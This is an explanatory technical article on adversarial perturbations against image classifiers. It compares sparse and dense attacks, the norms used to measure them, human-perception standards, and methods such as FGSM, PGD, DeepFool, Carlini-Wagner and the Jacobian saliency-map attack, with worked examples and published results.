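# Adversarial perturbations and the human eye: changing few pixels versus changing them invisibly

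## What do "sparse" and "imperceptible" mean for an adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input that an attacker computes to make the model give a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The best-known illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), shows a photograph of a panda that a classifier labelled correctly beside what looks like the same photograph, which the classifier labelled a gibbon. Nearly every pixel value in the second image differs by a tiny amount from the corresponding value in the first.

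Other attacks change only a few dozen pixels, often so strongly that they show up as coloured specks. A perturbation of this kind is sparse, and one that changes all or most of the pixels is dense. A computer can measure sparsity by counting the pixels that differ between two image files, but whether either kind of perturbation is imperceptible depends on what people see.

### What the attacker has to solve

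A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet (a benchmark collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), has 50,176 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the list contains 150,528 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (the maximum). The classifier uses the list to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

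The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. If "panda" has a logit of 9 and the runner-up, "gibbon", has a logit of 6, the margin is 3. The attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) minimises the margin by trying random changes to a few pixels and keeping the ones that lower it.

An attacker who can read the model's parameters can compute a gradient, which is a better guide than chance. The gradient gives the rate at which the margin, or the loss (the error score that training reduces), changes as each of the 150,528 values rises. Attacks with this access are called white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the output, which may be a score for every class or just the label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*,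 assume white-box access. They call this assumption realistic because an attacker without access can train a substitute model on the target's outputs, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images against the target.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. Carlini and Wagner point out that you can turn a targeted attack into an untargeted one by running it towards every class and keeping the closest result.

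Write x for the original image, y for its true label, δ for the perturbation and f for the classifier. A common form of the attacker's problem is then:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The problem is to find the smallest change that alters the label while keeping every value within the range an image can hold. A targeted attack replaces the condition that the label changes with f(x + δ) = t, where t is the wanted label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed the problem in this targeted form in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which gave adversarial examples their name. The problem is too hard to solve exactly when f is a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label t, and searched for a weight that produced label t with a small perturbation.

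The alternative is to fix a budget in advance, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and look for the most damaging perturbation within it. A minimum-size attack gives the size of the change needed for each image, and papers tend to report the median. A fixed-budget attack gives a success rate, which means little unless the budget is reported with it.

### Three measures of size

Everything now hangs on the bars around δ. They stand for a norm, a rule that boils the 150,528 changes down to one number. Three norms matter most here:

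- L0 is the number of values that changed at all.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest single change.

(Strictly, L0 is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count where it was. The name has stuck anyway.)

Shifting each of an image's 150,528 values by 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image file, gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 8/255 times the square root of 150,528, or about 12.2. Changing only 148 values from 0 to 1 gives nearly the same L2 norm, since the square root of 148 is also about 12.2.

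| | Every value changed by 8/255 | 148 values changed from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (values changed) | 150,528 | 148 |
| L2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| L-infinity | 0.031 | 1 |

A perturbation that changes roughly 1,016 values by 8/255 each has the same L2 size as one that changes a single value by the full range, because L2 squares each change before adding them. The first perturbation is about a thousand times larger than the second under L0, but about 32 times smaller under L-infinity.

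The choice of norm largely determines what the perturbation looks like. Under an L-infinity limit, leaving one value unchanged doesn't let the attacker change others more, so the perturbation tends to be dense. An L0 limit of k pixels restricts only how many pixels change, so the attacker can push each of them to the end of its range without adding to the count. Croce and colleagues build this into their attack, which sets each chosen pixel's red, green and blue values to either 0 or 1. Pixels at the limit of their range are called saturated.

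"Sparse" has no agreed cut-off. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, use the word for an attack that changes 0.04% of an image's pixels and for others that change 2.7%. Some researchers use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, because it is easier to optimise than a count of changed pixels. It often gives sparse perturbations, but Zhong and Liu (2024) stress in *Sparse-PGD* that it does not guarantee sparsity.

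Carlini and Wagner accept the norms as reasonable approximations of how different two images look to people, but add that no distance metric measures this perfectly.

### Counting pixels or counting colour values

The table above counts colour values, but many papers count pixels instead. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colours has changed, and say they see no point in a measure under which an attacker may alter one colour of a pixel but not another. Croce and Hein use the same rule, as do Zhong and Liu, who call it more meaningful than counting colour values. In *σ-zero* (2024), Cinà, Villani and colleagues count every colour value separately. An image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 places to make a change under their count and 1,024 under a pixel count.

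The number of changed pixels gives only a range for the number of changed values, and vice versa. A perturbation that touches n pixels changes between n and 3n values. The 148 changed values in the example could be spread over as many as 148 pixels (0.3% of the image) or as few as 50 (0.1%). Cinà and colleagues report that their attack needed a median of 11 changed values against one CIFAR-10 model, which could mean anywhere from 4 to 11 pixels, so the 11 can't be compared directly with a pixel count from another paper.

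The difference affects success rates as well as sizes, because a budget of 50 pixels lets the attacker set up to 150 values. Croce and colleagues ran the same attack under both rules and recorded the error rate of the attacked model:

| Model | Budget k | Error, k pixels | Error, k colour values |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, ImageNet | 50 | 98.2% | 92.8% |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 50 | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| ResNet trained against L2 attacks, CIFAR-10 | 24 | 85.7% | 63.4% |
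| ResNet trained against L1 attacks, CIFAR-10 | 24 | 81.0% | 38.3% |

VGG and ResNet are two standard network designs. The models in the last two rows were adversarially trained, meaning they were trained on attacked images so that they would resist attack. The choice of rule lowers the error rate by a few points on ordinary models, but by more than half on the last model, which is enough to change the conclusion about whether a defence works. Croce and colleagues say that the two settings are not directly comparable.

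### Three standards for the viewer

The human side needs the same care, because "people won't notice" can mean at least three things. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, separated them when they sorted attacks by what the attacker may do. In slightly different words from theirs:

- A perturbation is imperceptible if people cannot tell the altered image from the original, even with the two side by side.
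- The altered image is recognisable if people still give it the original label, whether or not they see the change.
- It is unsuspicious if people who see it alone do not take it for tampered.

Each standard implies a different experiment. For the first, viewers see both images together and say whether they are the same. For the second, they see only the altered image and say what it shows. For the third, they again see only the altered image, but say whether anything looks wrong with it.

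An imperceptible change to an ordinary photograph will meet the other two standards almost automatically. Nothing much follows in the other direction. A cat with thirty bright specks across it is recognisable and fails the rest. A photograph with slightly warmer colours fails side by side with the original, yet nobody who saw it alone would think twice. And a handwritten 3 that someone has neatly extended into an 8 is perfectly unsuspicious but no longer recognisable as a 3. (A classifier that answers "8" has made no mistake, so this last one is no use as an attack.)

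Gilmer and colleagues give cases where only the weaker standards apply. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past a copyright filter, and the audience will put up with odd cropping or a thick border if they can follow the fight, so the video only has to be recognisable. A group of banned people trying to get one member past face-recognition cameras and a few guards needs a disguise that looks like a real, uncovered face. It doesn't have to look like any particular person's face, so there is no original to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues' "non-suspicious" category includes inputs like this, which the attacker makes from scratch.

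None of these standards is all-or-nothing in practice. Gilmer and colleagues note that whether people spot a change depends on how long they have to look and whether they have a reason to look for differences. Experiments therefore produce a detection rate, the share of altered images that people flag as different or suspicious, which depends on the viewing conditions as much as on the perturbation.

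### How imperceptibility got into the definition

Szegedy and colleagues studied changes too small to see because they were testing an assumption about generalisation. The assumption was that a classifier that handles an image correctly should also handle every image in a tiny neighbourhood around it, since so small a change cannot turn one object into another. When people cannot see the perturbation, the true label is clearly unchanged, so the classifier's new answer is wrong.

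Their evidence for the claim about human vision was informal. They printed randomly chosen examples for AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, so that readers could judge for themselves. The network labelled every one of the altered images an ostrich. The average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit file and about a fifth of the 8/255 in the example above. The paper's wording varies between "hardly perceptible", "imperceptible" and "visually hard to distinguish". The distortions were much larger for MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, ranging from 0.058 to 0.14 depending on the model, or roughly 15 to 36 steps.

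The classifier's new answer counts as an error as long as a person can still recognise what the altered image shows, so the perturbation does not have to be imperceptible.

Goodfellow and colleagues then took their threshold for "too small to matter" from the precision of the image format. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to a perturbation that stays below that precision at every pixel. Their panda perturbation, computed from the sign of the gradient, used ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on their network's scale. On MNIST, though, they set ε to 0.25, a plainly visible change of a quarter of the way from black to white at every pixel. In a footnote, they explain that MNIST pixels amount to "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. This is a fair defence, but it shows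 only that the digits are still recognisable, whereas the panda example relied on the change being imperceptible, and the paper uses the same name for both standards.

Later papers still described adversarial perturbations as imperceptible but often allowed larger changes. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues remarked that perturbations in recent work were usually large enough to see. That same year, Akhtar and Mian's survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, described all three of Carlini and Wagner's attacks as "quasi-imperceptible", including the L0 attack, which puts no limit on how far a pixel may change. Croce and Hein, however, call the modified pixels clearly visible in their own example of an L0 attack, which changes 0.04% of the pixels. Zhong and Liu first describe adversarial perturbations in general as "imperceivable", then motivate sparse ones with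 broken pixels on LED screens and stickers on road signs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject with two pictures that seem identical to the human eye.

Not every definition of an adversarial example requires the change to be imperceptible. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) requires only that the input resemble a valid one to a human, which a visibly altered image can do. Gilmer and colleagues use a definition that doesn't mention human perception, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. By that definition, the cat with thirty bright specks and the panda are both adversarial examples.

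## How do gradient-sign attacks change every pixel at once?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack, produced the panda perturbation. From the gradient of the loss, Goodfellow and colleagues keep only the sign of each rate. If raising a value would raise the loss, the value goes up by ε, and if raising it would lower the loss, the value goes down by ε:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L is the loss for the true label y, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the image. Using only the sign of each gradient entry is the attacker's best move if the loss changes linearly with the image and the only limit is a cap on the change to each value. This holds even though some pixels affect the loss far more than others.

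### Four pixels, worked by hand

Take an image of four grey pixels with values 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, and suppose the gradient of the loss is (4, −2, 2, −1). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 then raises the loss by 0.04. If the loss is linear, a perturbation δ raises it by

4δ₁ − 2δ₂ + 2δ₃ − δ₄

Under an L-infinity cap of 0.1, each δ can take any value between −0.1 and 0.1 independently of the others, so the attacker can maximise each of the four terms separately. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 adds 0.4. Darkening the second adds 0.2, brightening the third adds 0.2, and darkening the fourth adds 0.1, for a total of 0.9. Leaving the fourth pixel unchanged would lower the total by 0.1 without allowing a larger change to any other pixel. This is why FGSM changes every value whose gradient isn't exactly zero.

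The total rise in loss is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Goodfellow and colleagues write this as εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the average absolute value of the gradient, and note that it grows with n even though the cap ε stays fixed. In their panda example, with a cap of 0.007 and 150,528 values, the loss rises by about 1,054 times m. Random noise of the same strength raises the loss very little because its helpful and unhelpful changes mostly cancel. If the gradient had the same absolute value everywhere, random signs would typically change the loss by less than 3 times m.

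### How the norm picks the pixels

The same gradient gives a different perturbation under a different limit:

| Limit | Change to the four pixels | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity at most 0.1 | +0.10, −0.10, +0.10, −0.10 | 0.9 |
| L2 at most 0.2 | +0.16, −0.08, +0.08, −0.04 | 1.0 |
| L1 at most 0.4 | +0.40, 0, 0, 0 | 1.6 |
| L0 at most 1 pixel | +0.50, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 |

(The first perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.2 and an L1 norm of 0.4, so the first three rows are comparable.)

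Under an L2 limit, the best attack changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. Under an L1 limit, a change of 0.1 uses the same amount of the allowance at any pixel, so the best attack changes only the pixel with the steepest gradient until it saturates, then moves to the next steepest. Under an L0 limit, the best choice depends on how far each pixel can change as well as on its gradient. Here it is the first pixel, which can rise by 0.5. If that pixel had started at 0.9, brightening it fully would have had an effect of only 0.4, and the third pixel would have been the better choice, with an effect of 1.4. The saliency-map attack JSMA builds on this idea of ranking pixels.

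*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a formula that covers most of the table. Under an Lp norm, the size of the best change to a pixel is proportional to the absolute value of its gradient raised to the power q − 1, where q = p/(p − 1). For L2 the power is 1, so the change is proportional to the gradient. For L-infinity the power is 0, so every pixel changes by the same amount. As p approaches 1, the power grows without limit. At p = 1.1 it is 10, so the first pixel, whose gradient is twice the second's, changes 1,024 times as much.

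### Where the straight line fails

Logistic regression is a two-class model that scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels. For this model, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the cap. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. On a deep network, FGSM only approximates the most damaging perturbation, but it still fooled one of their MNIST networks on 89.4% of images at the same ε.

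Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against the Inception v3 classifier. Capping the change to each pixel at 2/255 halved the accuracy, but raising the cap to 32/255 barely lowered it further. Accuracy approached zero only near 128/255, where people couldn't recognise the pictures either. Raising the cap probably had so little effect at first because FGSM takes a single step using the gradient at the original image, and that gradient is no longer accurate farther from the image.

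Researchers disagree about how linear these networks are. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by counting how many regions a path through the input space crosses, where the network is exactly linear within each region. The path from an image to its FGSM version crossed more regions than a path in a random direction, which the paper takes to refute the linear explanation. Carlini and Wagner, however, followed the target class's logit from original images to their own adversarial versions and found that it changed almost in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can hold, since the logit can bend slightly at many points along a path and still climb steadily, which is enough for FGSM to work.

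### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM with a small step size α and recomputes the gradient each time. After each step, BIM clips every pixel value to within ε of the original and to the valid range. They used a step of one level on the 0–255 scale, and their rule for the number of steps gave ten when ε was eight levels.

With a cap of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, the first step changes the four pixels from the earlier example by +0.05, −0.05, +0.05 and −0.05. If the gradient from then on is (3, −2, −1, −1), its third component has changed sign. The second step therefore returns the third pixel to its original value and takes the others to the cap. The third step would push those three past the cap, so clipping holds their changes at +0.10, −0.10 and −0.10, while the third pixel's change becomes −0.05. FGSM would have left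 that change at +0.10, which has the wrong sign. The perturbation is still dense, but the changes no longer all have the same size.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use the same loop but call it by its name in optimisation, projected gradient descent (PGD). Projection means moving to the nearest allowed point, which for an L-infinity cap is the same as clipping. They also start the loop at a random point within the cap instead of at the original image. The attacker can then restart from several points and keep the best result, which helps when one run gets stuck on a low peak of the loss. Their adversarially trained MNIST network was 93.2% accurate against a 40-step attack from one start, and 90.4% accurate when the attack used 20 starts.

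They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The local maxima of the loss that it reached were far apart but had nearly equal values, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher ones.

That presupposes a well-tuned PGD, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that its fixed step size often lets it down. Too large a step keeps jumping over the peak, and too small a step gets stuck near the start. Their Auto-PGD adjusts the step as it goes:

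1. It starts with a step of 2ε, enough to carry a value across its whole allowed range.
2. Each update combines the new step, with a weight of 0.75, and the previous move, with a weight of 0.25.
3. At set checkpoints (after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps in a run of 100), it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step if a whole interval at an unchanged step size has brought no new best.
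4. After halving, it goes back to the best point so far.

Auto-PGD requires the user to choose only the number of steps. With the usual loss, it beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models.

The usual loss, cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the true class's probability), can itself make the attack fail. If a network's logits for "panda" and "gibbon" are 900 and 600 instead of 9 and 6, the computer rounds the panda probability to 1 and the gradient to zero, so the attack has no signs to use. Croce and Hein therefore also use a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the loss.

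### The smallest change that works

The attacks so far all work within a fixed budget. DeepFool, a minimum-size attack, instead looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Suppose the four-pixel image has a margin of 0.5, and that changing each pixel lowers the margin at the same rate as it raised the loss. The smallest change under L2 follows the gradient, and its size is the margin divided by the gradient's L2 norm, 0.5/5 = 0.1. The pixels change by +0.08, −0.04, +0.04 and −0.02. FGSM with a cap of 0.1 would lower the margin by 0.9, nearly twice as much as necessary.

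With more than two classes, DeepFool does this calculation for every wrong class and moves the image toward the nearest boundary. It then recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes, usually in fewer than three rounds, and enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to push the image past the boundary. On the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report an average L2 perturbation of 0.19% of the image's norm, against 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison favors DeepFool, because FGSM isn't designed to keep the L2 norm small, and the researchers used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them. Under L-infinity, on four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were only two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

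Like Szegedy and colleagues' method, the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner minimises a weighted sum:

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

Here f is the amount by which the target class's logit falls short of the highest other logit, or zero once the target is ahead. If the constant c is too small, leaving the image unchanged minimizes the objective. If c is too large, the search reaches the target label but does little to keep the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. They also write each pixel value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over w, so they never have to clip.

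"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" tests seven versions of f, the function its attack uses to push an image towards the wrong class. The worst, based on cross-entropy, gave perturbations about three times as large as the best. The final changes can be so small that rounding to the 256 levels of an image file undoes the attack, so the paper repairs it by adjusting one pixel at a time. DeepFool and this attack both minimise the L2 norm, so their perturbations also tend to be dense, with larger changes where the gradient is steep.

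### What speed buys

Computing a gradient takes one forward pass through the network, to get the output, and one backward pass, to trace the loss back to the pixels. The settings above imply roughly these costs per image:

| Attack | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 pair |
| BIM, cap of 8/255 | 10 pairs |
| PGD on CIFAR-10 | 7 pairs in training, 20 in testing |
| Auto-PGD | 1 pair per step, often 100 steps |
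| DeepFool | usually under 3 rounds, with a gradient for every class in each |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | up to 200,000 pairs (20 values of c, 10,000 steps each) |

The last figure is generous: Carlini and Wagner say that 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the best result.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs so little computation that Kurakin and colleagues could attack 50,000 images at each of a series of limits on pixel change. Its speed also made adversarial training practical, because training constantly needs new adversarial examples and Szegedy and colleagues' method was too slow to supply them. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2%.

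A network can learn to resist FGSM and nothing else. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε had no resistance to PGD. They trained on PGD examples instead, which takes about eight times as many passes as ordinary training when the attack has seven steps. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that FreeAT, a fast training method, kept 40.2% accuracy at a cap of 8/255 but 0% at 16/255.

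### The standard test in 2025 and 2026

Most researchers now test with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, searches for a minimal perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search. A model counts as fooled on an image if any of the four succeeds. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One model's accuracy fell from the reported 66.9% to 26.9%.

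*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The usual setting for CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity cap of 8/255, according to *Auto-ART* (2026). Researchers also still use the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, for instance in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

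AutoAttack is no longer the strongest test. *Auto-ART* cites an attack that beat it on 16 of 20 defences, and *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) cites one that matched its results with 100 iterations instead of 4,900. An attack's performance also depends on the software used to run it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result any of them found. Auto-PGD was among the leaders, but its score on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% in one code library and 26% in another.

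Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to ranking models at a single ε because the ranking can change with ε. They combine minimum-size attacks instead. Under L2, this combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences with 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. They also note that current benchmarks don't cover sparse perturbations, so a high rank on RobustBench isn't evidence that a model can withstand an attack on twenty pixels.

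## How does a saliency-map attack choose its pixels?

An attacker who may change only twenty or thirty pixels has to decide which ones. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted white-box attack. JSMA scores every pixel by how much changing it would help produce the attacker's chosen label, changes the highest-scoring pixels as much as possible, and repeats until the network outputs that label.

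The term "saliency map" comes from an older tool that shows which parts of an image a network's answer depends on. Neither that tool's map nor the attack's map describes where people look.

### Scoring a single pixel

FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, which for a 28-by-28 MNIST digit contains 784 derivatives, one per pixel. JSMA uses the Jacobian, which contains a derivative for every combination of pixel and class, or 7,840 with ten classes.

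Papernot and colleagues first show how these rates are useful on a toy network with two inputs and one output. They trained it to compute a logical AND, so its output should be near 1 only if both inputs round to 1. The network correctly outputs 0.11 for the inputs 1 and 0.37, but it outputs 0.95 for 1 and 0.43, which is wrong because 0.43 still rounds to 0. The Jacobian spikes around these points and is small wherever either input is close to 0, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change is worth trying.

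On an image classifier, JSMA boils each pixel's ten rates down to two. Write Z for the logits, t for the target class and xᵢ for the value of pixel i:

A = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ (how fast the target's logit rises as the pixel brightens)

B = Σ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ over all j ≠ t (how fast the other classes' logits rise, added together)

The pixel's score is then

S = A · |B|, or 0 if A < 0 or B > 0

The attack rejects any pixel that, if brightened, would lower the target class's score or raise the combined score of the other classes. An attacker who wants to darken pixels reverses both conditions.

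Because the score is the product of A and |B|, it favours pixels that both raise the target class's output and lower the combined output of the other classes. A pixel with A = 10 and B = −0.1 scores 1, the same as a pixel with A = 1 and B = −1, although the first raises the target's output far more.

### Why the attack looks at pairs

Very few pixels pass both tests on their own, according to Papernot and colleagues, so JSMA adds the rates of two pixels and tests the sums. In their example, pixel p has A = 5 and B = 0.1, and pixel q has A = −0.5 and B = −6. Pixel p fails because it very slightly raises the other classes, despite raising the target strongly, and pixel q fails because it lowers the target a little, although it lowers the other classes much more. Their sums are A = 4.5 and B = −5.9, so the pair passes easily.

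The table adds a made-up third pixel, r, which passes on its own:

| Pixels brightened | A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| q | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| r | 2 | −3 | 6 |
| p and q | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |
| p and r | 7 | −2.9 | 20.3 |
| q and r | 1.5 | −9 | 13.5 |

A search over single pixels would choose r and reject p and q, but the search over pairs chooses p and q. Searching groups of three would make still more pixels eligible, but an MNIST image has about 80 million such groups.

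### A full run

On MNIST, the attack goes like this:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still in the search, and take the best pair.
3. Add 1 to both pixels, and clip them to the valid range.
4. Remove both pixels from the search.
5. Stop if the network now outputs the target label, if the budget has run out, or if no pixels are left. Otherwise go back to step 1.

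Papernot and colleagues set the budget at 14.5% of the pixels. At two pixels per round, this allows 56 rounds and 112 changed pixels.

Adding 1 takes any chosen pixel to white or beyond, and clipping then sets it to exactly 1, which is white. The researchers chose this step after noticing that smaller ones made the attack change more pixels, as you'd expect when the budget limits the number of pixels changed but not the size of each change.

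JSMA chooses a pixel by its derivatives, which are reliable only for small changes, but then changes it by the largest possible amount. A pixel already at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, yet it uses as much of the pixel budget as a black pixel that turns white. The attack also never reverses a change, so a poor early choice stays in the image. JSMA finds a small set of pixels that works, but not necessarily the smallest.

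### Results on handwritten digits

The target network was a version of LeNet, an early design for reading digits, with 99.41% accuracy on the MNIST test set. Papernot and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of MNIST's training, validation and test sets and tried to turn every image into each of the nine other digits. Of the 270,000 attempts, 97.1% succeeded. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784, and took less than a second each on a machine with a graphics processor.

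Raising the budget beyond 14.5% barely increased the success rate. That limit is also close to the point where people in the researchers' test started misreading many more digits.

Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy, and 1 and 7 were very hard. This is probably because the attack can only add white, and MNIST digits are white strokes on black. Extra white can bring a 1 closer to an 8, but it can't erase the loops of an 8 to leave a 1. Papernot and colleagues could also predict the difficulty before attacking by counting how many pixel pairs passed both tests in the first round, because attacks were harder when fewer pairs passed.

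Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, although the successful ones changed slightly fewer pixels (3.62%). The researchers suggest that darkening pixels removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. I expect it also matters that most of an MNIST image is already black, which leaves little to darken.

 

Darkening pixels can still work, though. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, later did it on MNIST with 100% success, but they set no limit on how much of the image could change and counted only the easiest wrong label for each image.

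Papernot and colleagues also started from an all-black image and let JSMA brighten pixels until the network classified the image as each digit in turn. People could clearly recognise the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5, which the researchers took as a sign that the map identifies pixels relevant to each class. When Carlini and Wagner repeated this with their own, sparser L0 attack, none of the results looked like digits. The recognisable shapes may therefore be partly due to JSMA changing more pixels than necessary.

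After Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 JSMA examples to the training set, the success rate of new attacks fell by 7.2%, and the attacks had to change 37.5% more pixels on average. They also found that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the attacked digits than in the originals, so a simple program could detect the attack on MNIST. They saw no reason to assume this would hold for other kinds of input.

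### What the pair search costs

An image with n values has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and JSMA scores all the remaining ones in every round:

| Image | Values | Pairs in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 by 28, grey | 784 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32, colour | 3,072 | 4,717,056 |
| ImageNet, 299 by 299, colour | 268,203 | about 36 billion |

Doubling the height and width of an image gives it four times as many pixels and about sixteen times as many pairs of pixels. *Adversarial-Playground* (2017), which presents a web tool for visualising attacks, identifies choosing the pair as JSMA's main computational difficulty. The tool includes a heuristic version of the attack that runs faster with comparable accuracy.

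Carlini and Wagner made a public implementation of JSMA 50 times faster but still couldn't run it on ImageNet. They estimated that each round would take 2³⁶ operations (about 69 billion), counting each pair in both orders. When they dropped the pair search, the success rate fell dramatically, so they reported a 0% success rate for JSMA on ImageNet because the full attack needed too much computation to run.

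On MNIST they could run it without a budget. The logit version then changed 56 pixels on average for a randomly chosen target and 180 for the hardest one. Their network was different, but the original average of 32 seems to depend partly on the budget, which excludes the images that would have needed the most changes.

### Logits or probabilities

Papernot and colleagues wrote their formula with class probabilities but used logits in their experiments, because the softmax function produces extreme derivatives. Other researchers have tried both versions.

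The formula is much simpler with probabilities because they add up to 1. Whatever the target gains, the other classes lose, so B is always −A. The two rejection conditions become one, the score becomes A², and the best pair is the two pixels with the largest A. The attacker can find it by sorting 784 numbers instead of scoring 306,936 pairs. Pixels like p and q, which fail the conditions individually but pass as a pair, can occur only with logits.

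So in principle, the probability version avoids the computation that kept JSMA from running on ImageNet. But Carlini and Wagner recorded a 0% success rate for both versions, and they don't say which one they ran when they dropped the pair search.

Using logits also has a drawback, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) illustrate in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. If a class has a logit of −100, its probability is practically zero and stays practically zero when the logit rises to −90, whereas lowering the top class's logit from 10 to 0 changes the probabilities a great deal. JSMA counts both as a change of 10. It can therefore reject a pixel that would help the target class a lot, only because that pixel also raises the logit of a class that has no chance of being predicted.

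It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Wiyatno and Xu found that, for the easiest target, the attack took about three times as many changes with logits as with probabilities (52.0 against 17.9 on MNIST, and 42.2 against 15.5 on CIFAR-10). For random targets, Carlini and Wagner found a smaller gap on MNIST (56 against 45) and the opposite result on CIFAR-10, where the logit version took 58 changes and the probability version took 110.

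The choice made a much bigger difference against defensive distillation, a defence from 2015 that had seemed to stop JSMA. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, such as 100, then trains a second network the same way, using the first network's probabilities as labels. The second network then runs without the division, so its logits are about 100 times as large as usual, which makes the gradients of the probabilities vanish. Against such a network, the probability version succeeded on 0.1% of MNIST images in Wiyatno and Xu's tests.

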